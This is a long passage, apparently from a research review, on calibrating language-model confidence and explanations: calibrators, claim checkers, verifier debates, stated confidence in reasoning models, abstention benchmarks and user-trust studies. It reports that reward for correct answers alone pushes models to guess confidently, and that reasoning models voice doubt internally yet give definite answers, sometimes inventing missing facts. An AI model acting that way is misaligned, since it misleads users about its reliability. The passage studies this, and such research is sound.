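It is also unclear what the score measured on this task. Ye and Durrett acknowledge that factuality does not really apply to e-SNLI explanations and that they computed the overlap with the premise only by analogy. The calibrator has a separate weight on *v* for each label. If explanations for one label tend to repeat more of the premise than those for another, the score could improve accuracy without detecting any false explanations.

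### Deciding which questions to answer

On HotpotQA, the calibrator adjusted the confidence in each answer without changing the answer. This helps a system that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, starting with those where its confidence is highest. A coverage-accuracy curve plots the accuracy of those answers at each level of coverage, and the area under the curve sums up how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

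Suppose a system gives four answers and three are right. If it ranks the wrong one last, accuracy is 100% at coverages of 25%, 50% and 75%, and 75% at full coverage, for an average of 94%. If it ranks the same four answers with the wrong one first, the accuracies are 0%, 50%, 67% and 75%, for an average of 48%.

The area also depends on accuracy, which makes methods harder to compare. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the area equals the accuracy *a*. If every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one, the area is *a* − *a* ln *a*, or about 90% for an accuracy of 58%.

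InstructGPT's area on HotpotQA was 59.6 without explanations, 64.4 with an explanation before the answer, and 68.8 after calibration on 64 labelled examples. The researchers describe the total gain as 7 points, but their table gives 9.2. The first rise, of 4.8 points, is about the same as the 5-point rise in accuracy, so explaining first seems to have improved the answers but not their ranking. The remaining 4.4 points must come from better ranking, since the calibrator changed no answers. Rescaling the probability alone could not have produced this gain, because it doesn't change the order of the answers. A calibrator that replaced the overlap score with features from a separate language model reached 66.1. These figures are averages over five trials that varied by about 3 points, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

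A guarantee about the error rate of a system that can decline to answer can be misleading if it uses the wrong measure of error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer from the share of given answers that are wrong. If a system answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 5 wrong, the first rate is 5% and the second is 50%. The second matters more to someone who has received an answer.

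### Calibrating with feature attributions

The same researchers had already calibrated models with a different kind of evidence. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, used feature attributions, which are numbers that estimate how much each word of the input influenced the prediction. One of their two methods, LIME, masks different sets of words, records how the prediction changes, and fits the formula

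g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if word *i* is visible and 0 if it is masked. The weight φᵢ is the word's attribution. The researchers added up the attributions by type of word, such as proper nouns in the question. They then trained a classifier on 500 labelled examples to predict from these sums, and from simpler features, whether the model's answer was right. A model that pays little attention to the names in a question, for instance, is more likely to be wrong.

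The model was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on SQuAD. The table gives the area under the curve on three other datasets, computed with F1 instead of accuracy.

| Dataset | Model's own confidence | Calibrator without attributions | Calibrator with attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with a planted sentence | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

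Attributions helped most against Jia and Liang's inserted-text attack. On the quarter of attacked questions where the calibrator was most confident, the model's F1 was 92.3, about the same as its 92.2 on SQuAD without attacks. The calibrator often detected when the inserted sentence had misled the model, but it did not prevent the model from being misled, which is what a rationalizer tries to do. On the other two datasets, attributions added only 1 or 2 points.

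The calibrator also beat the model's own confidence when moved between TriviaQA and HotpotQA without new training. It failed when either its training data or its test data contained the planted sentences, so what it learned about the attack was specific to that attack. *CATfOOD* (2023) extended the method with attributions that use the model's internal values and with features that represent the meaning of the important words.

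Attributions come from experiments on the model, so they provide some evidence of what influenced the answer. A written explanation may provide none, and the overlap score compares it only with the passage. But attributions require running the model many times for each question, while a written explanation comes with the answer.

### From word overlap to trained checkers

Ye and Durrett considered word overlap a weak signal and suggested replacing it with an entailment model or a language model that checks the explanation. Researchers have since built many such checkers, mainly to test whether a source document supports AI-written claims, which is what Ye and Durrett call factuality. This still matters in practice. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, cite an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when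 summarizing documents.

Early checkers were entailment and question-answering models. *MiniCheck* (2024) showed that a model with 770 million parameters, trained on errors generated by GPT-4, could check claims as accurately as GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost. The same paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, which combines datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject, so guessing scores 50%.

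Progress on this benchmark has been slow. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists Qwen3-32B, a general language model, at 77.6%. In November 2026, the best published system scored 79.45%, and Hobbs and Hinson reported 79.51% for their own company's engine, which combines the judgments of three models. Those two systems are tied, given an uncertainty of about a point in either direction. On ExpertQA, one of the 11 datasets, all the leading systems scored only about 60%.

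Two of the three models in that engine, used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If a checker made errors at these rates on InstructGPT's HotpotQA explanations, regardless of whether the answer was right, it would pass 177 of the 199 factual explanations and 17 of the 51 nonfactual ones. By this rough calculation, about 70% of the answers that passed would be right, compared with 62% with no check and 76% with a perfect one. Even a good checker would therefore achieve only a little over half of the possible gain.

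Checkers with similar balanced accuracy can also make different mistakes. The engine's third model was stricter than the other two when used alone. The engine counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree, so it accepted 2.7 points more of the supported claims than the strict model did, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. Which is better depends on whether a false alarm or a missed error does more harm.

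An entailment model may still be a better choice than a language model asked for an overall judgment. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing numbers of factual errors to answers and measured whether the checkers' scores fell, using a rank correlation in which −1 means that scores always fell as errors increased. Language models that judged the whole answer reached −0.79 and −0.86. When a language model only split the answer into sentences and an entailment model classified them, the correlation was −0.96. The models differed in size and type, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking sentence by sentence.

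### Checkers that explain their verdicts

Most checkers give only a verdict, which leaves the user to find the error. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give reasons as well. They report that it outperformed GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's o3 across 12 tasks. During reinforcement learning, the model earned one reward for a correct verdict and another if its explanation enabled a weaker model to reach the correct verdict from the same document and claim.

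The second reward encourages useful explanations but does not test whether they are factual. An explanation that gave the right verdict but misquoted the document might earn the same reward. A similar filter on the model's earlier training data kept an explanation only if it made the correct label more probable. A user who relies on such an explanation to find the error would still have to check it against the source.

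Reasoning seems to improve the verdicts. In Si and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 84.4 with reasoning and 76.8 without. These averages cannot be compared with the leaderboard's, because models score between 68 and 81 on ExpertQA in this paper.

### Scoring explanations of images

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) presents a close successor to Ye and Durrett's method, for models that answer questions about images. It scores their explanations on two separate measures instead of word overlap. To measure visual fidelity, a language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about details of the image, an image-and-text model answers them, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. This corresponds to factuality, except that the explanation is checked against the image instead of the passage.

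The other score, contrastiveness, is a stricter form of consistency. An entailment model estimates how strongly the explanation supports each possible answer, and the score is the chosen answer's share of the total:

P(explanation entails chosen answer) / Σⱼ P(explanation entails answer *j*).

In one example, a model wrongly identified the time of day in a photograph as noon instead of afternoon. Its explanation mentioned a clock on a building but not the time it showed, and wrongly described the shadows as those of midday. The explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98, so it would have passed an ordinary consistency test. But it also supported "afternoon" with a probability of 0.72, which reduced its contrastiveness to 0.57. Its visual fidelity was 0.50, so the product of the two scores was about 0.29.

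The researchers tested three models on three datasets. The product was on average 0.161 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 0.100 for the best earlier score. The average of the two scores gave a smaller difference, 0.112, but had a lower expected calibration error than the product (0.197 against 0.234). The product would therefore be better for choosing which answers to give, and the average for reporting a probability.

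The method did not work for GPT-4o on VizWiz, a dataset of questions from blind and low-vision people about their own photographs. Its wrong answers scored slightly higher than its right ones. He and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dataset, which counts some valid answers as wrong. GPT-4o was also the default checker of visual details, so it sometimes checked its own explanations, but smaller models gave similar results as checkers.

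### Challenging an explanation when there is no source

A checker that compares an explanation with a passage does not need to know the subject. But many questions come without a passage, and then the checker has to judge the claims from its own knowledge. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model defend its answer with three to five separate claims. A second model, the verifier, accepted the defense, rejected it or questioned its weakest claim. The researchers counted an answer as reliable if the verifier accepted the defense and the first model had never changed its answer.

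On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The method marked 77% of answers as reliable, and 84.2% of those were right, compared with 52.2% of the others. A simpler method, having Sonnet answer each question eight times, did better. All eight answers agreed on 72% of questions, and Sonnet got 91.5% of those right, but this took eight model calls per question instead of about three.

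The two methods caught partly different errors. A stricter version, in which the verifier had to ask at least one question before accepting, withheld approval from 8 of the 12 unanimous wrong answers, but also from 27 of the 130 unanimous right ones. Both methods approved the answer on 54% of the questions, and 96.3% of those answers were right.

Approval became misleading when the questions were too hard for the verifier. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert questions, 15.2% of the answers that Haiku approved were right, compared with 22.3% of the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku questioned claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess. Approval was informative again when GPT-5.5 defended answers against Gemini 3.1 Pro: 59.0% of approved answers were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest. Calculating this gap requires knowing which answers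 are right, although the paper describes its loss as a warning that needs no known answers. An operator would therefore need to test the verifier on solved questions from the same field before relying on its approval.

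## Confidence estimates from models that reason

Ye and Durrett's calibrator needs a passage to compare an explanation with, and Sedoc and colleagues' method needs a second model. A confidence estimate can also come from the answering model alone, based either on several chains of thought for the same question or on a number the model states after reasoning.

### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model gives ten answers. It is 90% confident in five of them, and four of those are right. It is 60% confident in the other five, and two of those are right.

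With the *n* answers sorted by confidence into groups B₁, …, B_M, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where acc is a group's accuracy and conf its average confidence. The gaps here are 0.1 and 0.2, and each group contains half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.

The Brier score looks at each answer separately:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²,

where qᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The sum is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Lower is better on both measures.

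If the model had instead stated 60% for all ten answers, its ECE would be 0. But its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than before, because the Brier score also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A third measure, AUROC, measures only this separation, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.71 for the original confidences and would be 0.5, no better than chance, if every answer got 60%.

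### Agreement, stability and stated confidence

Wang and colleagues used self-consistency to raise accuracy, but it also provides a confidence estimate, which is the share of sampled chains that end in the chosen answer. If three of five chains end in 25, the confidence in 25 is 60%. Like the majority vote, the estimate fails when most chains share a mistake.

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, also take the quality of each explanation into account. Their method has four steps:

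1. The model writes several explanations e₁, …, e_N for a multiple-choice question *q*.
2. It estimates the probability ρₙ that each explanation follows logically from the question.
3. It reads the question with one explanation at a time and assigns a probability to each possible answer.
4. A program averages these probabilities, giving more weight to explanations with a higher ρₙ.

In symbols, the confidence in answer *a* is

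p̂(a | q) = Σₙ (ρₙ / Σₖ ρₖ) · p(a | q, eₙ).

Suppose that two explanations each have a ρ of 0.9 and make answer A 90% likely, while a third has a ρ of 0.2 and makes A only 10% likely. The confidence in A is 82%. Simple agreement would give 67%, because it counts the weak explanation as much as the others.

The table shows average results on five multiple-choice datasets, with five samples per question for the last two methods.

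| Source of confidence | GPT-3.5 AUROC | GPT-3.5 ECE | GPT-4 AUROC | GPT-4 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.671 | 0.144 |
| Agreement among chains | 0.789 | 0.150 | 0.801 | 0.137 |
| Stability of explanations | 0.800 | 0.189 | 0.859 | 0.139 |

Stable explanations separated GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones better than agreement did, but its percentages were no better calibrated. The method is therefore more useful for choosing which answers to give than for telling a user how likely an answer is to be right. The check in step 2 seems to contribute little. When the researchers gave every explanation equal weight, GPT-3.5's AUROC averaged 0.805, against 0.811 for the full method in the same test.

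### Stating confidence after reasoning

Asking a model for its confidence needs only one response. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models express their confidence better than ordinary ones. Both kinds had to reason step by step, assess their confidence and pick one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1). They compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. The table shows two of the pairs on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, which mainly test factual knowledge.

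| Model | Type | TriviaQA accuracy (%) | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy (%) | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | Ordinary | 71.8 | 0.129 | 51.7 | 0.297 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Reasoning | 72.7 | 0.042 | 49.1 | 0.195 |
| GLM-4 | Ordinary | 81.4 | 0.084 | 64.0 | 0.246 |
| GLM-Z1 | Reasoning | 82.4 | 0.029 | 57.0 | 0.209 |

The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The paper's tables give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3, so one set is probably a copying error.) On NonambigQA, both reasoning models in the table were better calibrated despite being less accurate, so the improvement did not come simply from getting more answers right.

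To find out which part of the reasoning matters, the researchers removed passages from R1-Distill-Qwen's chains and had the model state its confidence again. On TriviaQA, removing the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence raised its ECE from 0.042 to 0.063. Removing the places where it considered alternatives or changed its mind raised its ECE to 0.161, about as high as with no chain at all (0.150). The remaining text contained only the case for the final answer, which may be why the model became overconfident. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the prompt contained three examples of reasoning that weighs alternatives. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

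Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, reached a less favorable conclusion. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five datasets, and found that the models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. For every model except Claude, ECE rose almost exactly in line with falling accuracy, as would be expected if their confidence stayed high however hard the questions were.

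Longer reasoning had mixed effects on Claude and o3-mini. On the science questions of GPQA, going from the lowest to the highest level of reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which every model scored below 40%, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose by more. On questions that the models got wrong at every level, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on those questions is zero by definition, so ECE equals the average confidence, and the result does not show whether confidence in right answers rose as well.

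These two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mei and colleagues showed that reasoning models are overconfident, but they did not test ordinary models, so they did not show that reasoning was the cause. Yoon and colleagues also found some overconfidence, since R1-Distill-Qwen rarely stated a confidence below 55%. They found that calibration improved steadily over the course of a chain, but not reliably when they added "Wait" to prolong it. Mei and colleagues compared long chains with longer ones, which is closer to this second test. Some reasoning therefore seems to improve calibration, while extra reasoning may only make a model more confident in a wrong guess if it lacks the fact it needs.

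### Questions without an answer

A model that can estimate its confidence may still fail to use the estimate. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tests whether models decline to answer when they should. For example, a user gives a medicine's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give their dog, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The benchmark's 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions. A language model judges whether each response declines to answer, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

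The researchers compared two reasoning models, s1.1 and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models declined unanswerable questions 24% less often. The drop extended to mathematics and science, where reasoning models are usually strongest. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better, and sometimes worse, at declining unanswerable ones.

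Both s1.1 and R1-Distill-Qwen derive from Qwen2.5-32B, so a different starting model cannot explain why one study found a decline and the other an improvement. A more likely reason is that the studies measured different behavior. Yoon and colleagues asked for confidence, and for some models they inserted a sentence to make the model assess it. Kirichenko and colleagues checked whether models abstained in their final answers, without asking about confidence in the prompt. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up information missing from the question.

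*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, both kinds of model declined more often when the prompt described when to do so. Reasoning models may therefore have useful information about their own uncertainty that affects their answers only when the user asks for it. A direct test would measure stated confidence and declining on the same questions, which neither study did.

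### Why a reward for correct answers encourages guessing

Kirichenko and colleagues also examined successive versions of the Tülu 3 models and found that they declined to answer less often after the training stage that rewarded correct answers. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns 0, a guess with probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of *p*. Guessing therefore earns more on average than saying "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being correct.

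Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted a Brier term from the reward:

R = c − (q − c)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when *q* = *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the average reward is 0.49 for stating 70%, 0.45 for stating 50% and 0.40 for stating 100%. A model that states its true chance gets an average reward of *p*², which grows with *p*, so it should also choose the answer that is most likely to be right.

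The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, which keeps the model from scoring better by answering wrongly on purpose. A logarithmic penalty, which subtracts −log *q* for a right answer with stated confidence *q* and −log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, would not prevent this. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0.

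The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy (%) | Other datasets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
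| Reward for correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness scored the same as a model that always states 100% confidence. Its ECE was 0.37, equal to its share of wrong answers, and its AUROC was 0.5. Adding the Brier term left accuracy about the same and made the stated confidence informative. On mathematics, the term lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. A separate classifier, trained afterwards to predict whether the correctness-only model was right, nearly matched the model trained with the Brier term on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07, but did worse on the other datasets and required a second large model.

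A model trained with the Brier term still answers when it is unsure, rather than declining, but attaches a low confidence. This is because an honest guess earns p², which is never less than 0. A user or a program then has to decide which answers are too uncertain to use.

### Guessing in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining. Answering therefore pays only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is

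wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

The table gives this rate for several leading models. The figures for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate (%) |
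|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4 |

Developers can evidently build leading models that rarely guess. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed more often at high effort than at medium. This resembles the results for s1.1, but one model is little evidence of a general pattern.

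A model can have a high hallucination rate and still give few wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong and gave partial answers or declined on the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 57%, close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra. A year earlier, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at high effort, so about half of all its answers were wrong. The current version of the test omits questions that had become too easy, so the comparison probably understates the progress.

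The hallucination rate depends only on whether a model answers, not on how confident it is, so it doesn't measure calibration. Suppose a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated, and answering every question gives it the best expected score. But it declined none of the 20 questions it got wrong, so its hallucination rate is 100%. A model that always declines would have a rate of 0%, however little it knew. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model than the others, has one of the lowest rates on the test, 8%. The test also covers only recalled facts, so it provides little evidence about a model's confidence after a long calculation.

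## How explanations change what users accept

Language models usually give users an answer and an explanation but no confidence score, so users have to judge from the explanation how far to trust the answer. Experiments on how well people do this measure what they say about a system, what they do with its answers, or both, and the two measures can give different results.

### Acceptance, accuracy and stated trust

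Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. For each question, the user either accepts the system's answer or chooses the opposite. The table gives invented results, first without explanations and then with them.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 49 → 56 | 12 → 19 |
| User rejects | 21 → 14 | 18 → 11 |

Explanations raise the number of answers the user accepts from 61 to 75, but the number of correct decisions stays at 67. Without explanations, the user accepts 49 right answers and rejects 18 wrong ones. With explanations, the user accepts 56 right answers and rejects 11 wrong ones. Overreliance grows, with the user accepting 63% of the wrong answers instead of 40%.

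More generally, let *a* be the share of the system's answers that are right. If explanations raise acceptance by *r* percentage points for right answers and by *w* for wrong ones, the user's accuracy changes by

a · r − (1 − a) · w.

In the example, the change in accuracy is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 23.3 = 0. If acceptance rises equally for right and wrong answers, accuracy improves whenever the system is right more than half the time. An explanation can therefore raise accuracy just by making people more willing to accept any answer. Discernment, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, measures how well people tell the two apart. In the example, it falls from 30 points to 17.

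The formula assumes two possible answers. With four, a user who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

Stated trust, meaning the trust people report when asked, can change without any change in behavior. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers edit text that a language model had written about scientific papers. One interface gave ordinary citations. The other split the model's answers into separate claims, matched them with evidence in the papers and marked those without support. Participants trusted the model significantly less with the second interface, but they did not edit its text significantly more. A study of 26 people could miss a modest change in editing, so this is only weak evidence that behavior stayed the same.

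In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all from Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from language models. Of those who used such models, 49% said that these errors had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Surveys measure only stated trust, so this one could not show whether the people who reported a significant loss now reject more wrong answers.

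### Highlighted words and expert arguments

Much of the early evidence that explanations help came from tasks where the system was far better than the people using it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone judged 51.1% correctly, the system 87.0%, and people with the system's help 74.6%. Explanations can raise accuracy in such a task by getting people to follow the system more often, but people in this study would have been more accurate still if they had always followed it.

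In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore chose questions on which people and the system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Participants who had the system's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words that supported the answer. For the LSAT, one of the researchers had written a short argument for each option, including the wrong ones. After each question, participants learned whether they had been right.

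On the beer reviews, people who saw the system's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the system alone and 82% for people alone. When highlights for the system's answer were added, accuracy was 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and the LSAT, they raised accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong, and the two effects nearly canceled out.

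On the book reviews, by contrast, the highlights made people about 5% more accurate when the system was wrong. Most of the system's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the system less.

Participants' opinions of the explanations did not reliably indicate the explanations' effect. On beer reviews, 53% found the explanations useful when a researcher had picked the highlighted phrases, compared with 38% when a program had, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

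Other experiments from this period gave similar results on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined experiments from nine articles and measured each effect as the difference in average accuracy between two groups, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

| Comparison | Experiments | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
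|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help | 33 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 11 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |

The help came mainly from the advice. The data do not show that explanations added anything, though they may still matter in some cases, since the effect expected in a new experiment ranged from −0.59 to 0.74. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) reported the most negative result in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, where predictions tended to help people but explanations of them brought no further benefit. Bansal and colleagues' main comparison is separate evidence for the same conclusion. It is not included in the 0.07 because the meta-analysis classes a confidence score as a kind of explanation.

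In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled results from 27 articles with 7,706 participants. People performed slightly better when AI advice came with an explanation than with advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

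Explanations do help with some tasks. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people inspecting product images did better with a system that explained its output than with one that didn't, and they worked just as fast.

### Explanations in fluent prose

Most of these experiments used highlights, rules or similar cases as explanations. A language model instead writes a paragraph in support of its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how such paragraphs affected 308 adults in the United States.

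Each participant answered eight two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional language model that was right half the time, though participants did not know this. The researchers varied whether the response included an explanation and whether it included three links to sources. They generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy over right and wrong responses.

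| Response | Accepted when right (%) | Accepted when wrong (%) | Participants' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| With sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 |
| With both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

Participants who saw only an answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. These rates of overreliance are therefore probably higher than usual.

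The explanation raised acceptance by 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. Explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51, so the ratings did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Explanations also made participants more confident, and fewer wanted to ask a follow-up question. That share fell from 71.4% to 28.2% when the answer was right, and from 65.3% to 27.6% when it was wrong.

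Sources were more useful. They raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0. Adding an explanation to the sources brought acceptance of wrong answers most of the way back, to 76.9%.

Of the 308 participants, 189 opened none of the linked sources. When the response was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open any. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful people who would have done better anyway. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which a language model's citations often are not.

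Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent ones. Contradictions therefore seem to warn some readers. Ye and Durrett similarly found that inconsistent explanations usually came with wrong answers. But the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

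### Length and expressions of certainty

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, 301 people judged how likely a model's answers were to be right. They overestimated the models and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When they read the default explanations, their judgments had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions.

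The choice of questions may partly explain the overestimate. The researchers spread the questions evenly over high and low levels of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People accustomed to better performance would overestimate their accuracy. This cannot explain the low AUROC, which does not depend on how confident people are on average.

In a second experiment, the model stated that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Participants' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty and in length.

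An extra hundred words of explanation made people more confident but did not help them judge the answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of certainty. Both figures are low partly because the researchers had assigned the statements without regard to the model's actual confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Participants' confidence in these cases was better calibrated than with the default explanations, and it better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A system that matched its wording to its confidence might therefore improve people's judgments, but the researchers simulated this with existing data and did not test it on new participants.

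Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgments but not the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, which they gave after reading the model's. Most participants did not know the subjects well enough to correct the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Outside the laboratory, people could respond to doubt by looking the answer up or asking an expert, so a warning would be more useful than it was here.

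### Errors and tone in a chain of thought

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice mistakes in a chain of thought. Each of 800 crowd workers saw one image with a description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable, and the chain of thought behind the verdict.

The researchers began with chains of reasoning they checked for errors. They left some unchanged and put one kind of error into each of the others, by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

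| Chain of thought | Reported an error (%) | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
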